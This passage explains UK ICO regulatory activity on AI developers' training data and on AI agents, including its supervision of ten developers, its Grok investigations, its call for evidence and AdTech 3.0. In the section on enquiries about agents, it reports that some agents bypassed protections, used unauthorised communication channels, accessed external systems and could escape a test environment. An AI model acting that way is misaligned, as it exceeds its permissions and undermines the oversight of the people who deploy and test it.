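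The ten developers were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan reports that the ICO set up a programme in 2025 to supervise 11 companies. It chose them based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data.

The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO paused its supervisory work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. That investigation was still under way in October. Poireault reports two investigations, one into X.AI LLC and the other into X Internet Unlimited Company, covering the companies' use of personal data in relation to Grok and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos.

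The ICO wants developers who train models on personal data to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. One of its concerns is that people can sometimes extract training data from a finished model. Data scraped from the internet may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to a service), which an attacker could use to break into other systems.

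The developers' changes consist of clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO says the companies "have made, or committed to make" these changes. Anthropic, for example, had already updated its privacy policy for non-users. Apple said it would add details about its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment, according to Privacy Laws & Business.

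These commitments are useful but limited. They came from supervision, not from a finding that any of the ten had broken the law, and the ICO is monitoring whether the companies deliver. They also contain little about agents. If Apple explained its training data better, Priya still would not know which records a lettings company's agent had opened, and the lettings company could not cite its supplier's commitments as evidence of its own compliance.

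The ICO described its approach as "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate", and said it would intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or proceed without adequate safeguards. Its treatment of xAI shows it will use formal powers against a developer, although that case concerns the content Grok could generate, not an agent's actions.

### The enquiries about agents

The ICO had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. According to DIGIT, some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed external systems.

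An enquiry is a request for information. It does not mean the ICO has opened a formal investigation, as it has with X and X.AI, or found a breach. The reported conduct may be a security failure without breaching data protection law, which applies only if the agents processed personal data. For example, an agent that escaped a test environment and read public software code might raise serious safety questions but few about privacy.

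Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". This repeats the January report's position that organisations cannot blame their agents. In October the ICO was applying that position to named organisations and to things their agents had reportedly done, whereas the January report mostly discussed hypothetical cases.

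### The call for evidence

In its 37-page call for evidence, the ICO asks developers, deployers and experts how they manage the data protection risks of agents. For each of the document's six themes, the ICO describes the challenge, sets out "our expectations" and lists the evidence it wants. The table's count of these requests comes from Rijo (2026), *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*.

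| Theme | Requests | One thing the ICO asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Logs that record which agent acted and reveal any tampering |
| Transparency | 8 | Summaries after a task that show what the agent did and whose data it used |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers so that they can work out who is controller and who is processor |
| Automated decision-making | 5 | How logs can help decisions made in several stages comply with the law |
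| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | Real examples of checks on whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How developers assess legitimate interests when they train models that direct other agents |

The themes overlap heavily with the risks in the January report, but the ICO now wants much more specific evidence. In January it wrote that agents may need to keep readable and accurate records, and in October it asked how organisations make those records tamper-evident and link each action to an identifiable agent. If the lettings company had kept such a log, it could show Priya when its agent opened the other woman's court judgment.

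Transparency has the most requests, and fairness and purpose limitation have the fewest. The number of requests is a poor guide to how difficult a topic is. Maya's provider can fairly easily add a summary screen to its assistant, but it may struggle to define a purpose that covers every errand she might give the assistant. The request for real compatibility assessments could be especially valuable, because the January report included no sample wording for an agent's purpose.

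The phrase "our expectations" also marks a change from January, when the ICO said that its report did not explain its regulatory expectations. The October call for evidence does set out expectations, though it is still not guidance and nothing in it is binding. It refers readers to an ICO page on how the regulator uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. The call for evidence is therefore a better starting point than the January report for an organisation that wants to know how the ICO currently applies the law to agents.

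Seven further questions cover adoption, barriers and benefits, including one on whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or prevented the deployment of agents. The answers will need careful reading, because companies that find the rules inconvenient have a reason to call them uncertain. The ICO concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" and that organisational and technical solutions are also needed.

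The ICO will use the evidence in both the guidance on agents and the statutory code. The call closed on 20 November, which left the ICO little time to use the responses in any guidance due that winter.

### Online advertising as a test case

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published a week before the call closed, applies existing law to agents in online advertising. Its main finding is that language models and agents create no new set of data protection requirements, but can change how organisations need to understand and apply the existing ones. Besides the UK GDPR, these include the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003, which cover cookies and similar ways of storing or reading information on people's devices.

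Suppose Maya asks a chatbot for a washing machine that is easy to load because she has hurt her back. She may reveal more in the conversation than she would in a search, and the system may infer something she has not said, such as that she is off work. The ICO says the advertising company should know what information enters its system and which inferences influence the choice of advert, including any special category data. Maya should be able to recognise the advert as an advert and understand how what she typed may have affected it.

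The ICO also expects organisations to have evidence of how their suppliers use data, instead of relying only on labels or contractual assurances. This could be the hardest expectation to meet. A retailer that hands an advertising campaign to an agent remains accountable for it, even if several other companies supply the data, the model and the tools. The retailer may need technical information that a large supplier is reluctant to provide.

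The ICO also sees possible benefits in some new advertising models, which aim to involve fewer intermediaries, limit access to personal data or use less detailed signals about each person. The ICO stresses that the benefits depend on how organisations design the systems.

*AdTech 3.0* is more directly useful in practice than the January report because it applies existing law and ICO positions to particular uses. However, its finding covers only online advertising, which already relied on heavy automation and complex data flows before agents arrived, so agents may change less there than in medicine or lettings. The ICO also admitted in October that current methods of training foundation models create technical difficulties in complying with the law. Even if an advertiser needs no new rules to govern its agent, the agent may therefore depend on a model whose developer cannot fully comply with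 existing law.

### Regulators in other countries

The ICO's report was early, but whether it was first depends on what kind of work counts. It appeared two weeks before Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, and almost six weeks before the Spanish data protection authority's document on agents. Regulators had discussed the subject before any of these publications. The ICO raised it with its G7 counterparts during 2025 and contributed to an internal DRCF study that summer.

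The three documents also have different purposes. Singapore's framework advises organisations on governing agents in general, so it covers much more than personal data, whereas Spain's document is guidance on data protection. The Spanish authority published its guidance on agents weeks after the ICO's report, while the ICO was still collecting evidence for its own guidance in November. The Irish regulator was at an even earlier stage in December, when it reported talks with technology companies.

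An organisation that operates in both the UK and Spain can take practical measures from the Spanish guidance, since the two countries' laws share an origin. However, the ICO may reach different conclusions, especially on automated decisions, where the DUAA has moved UK law away from the EU's.
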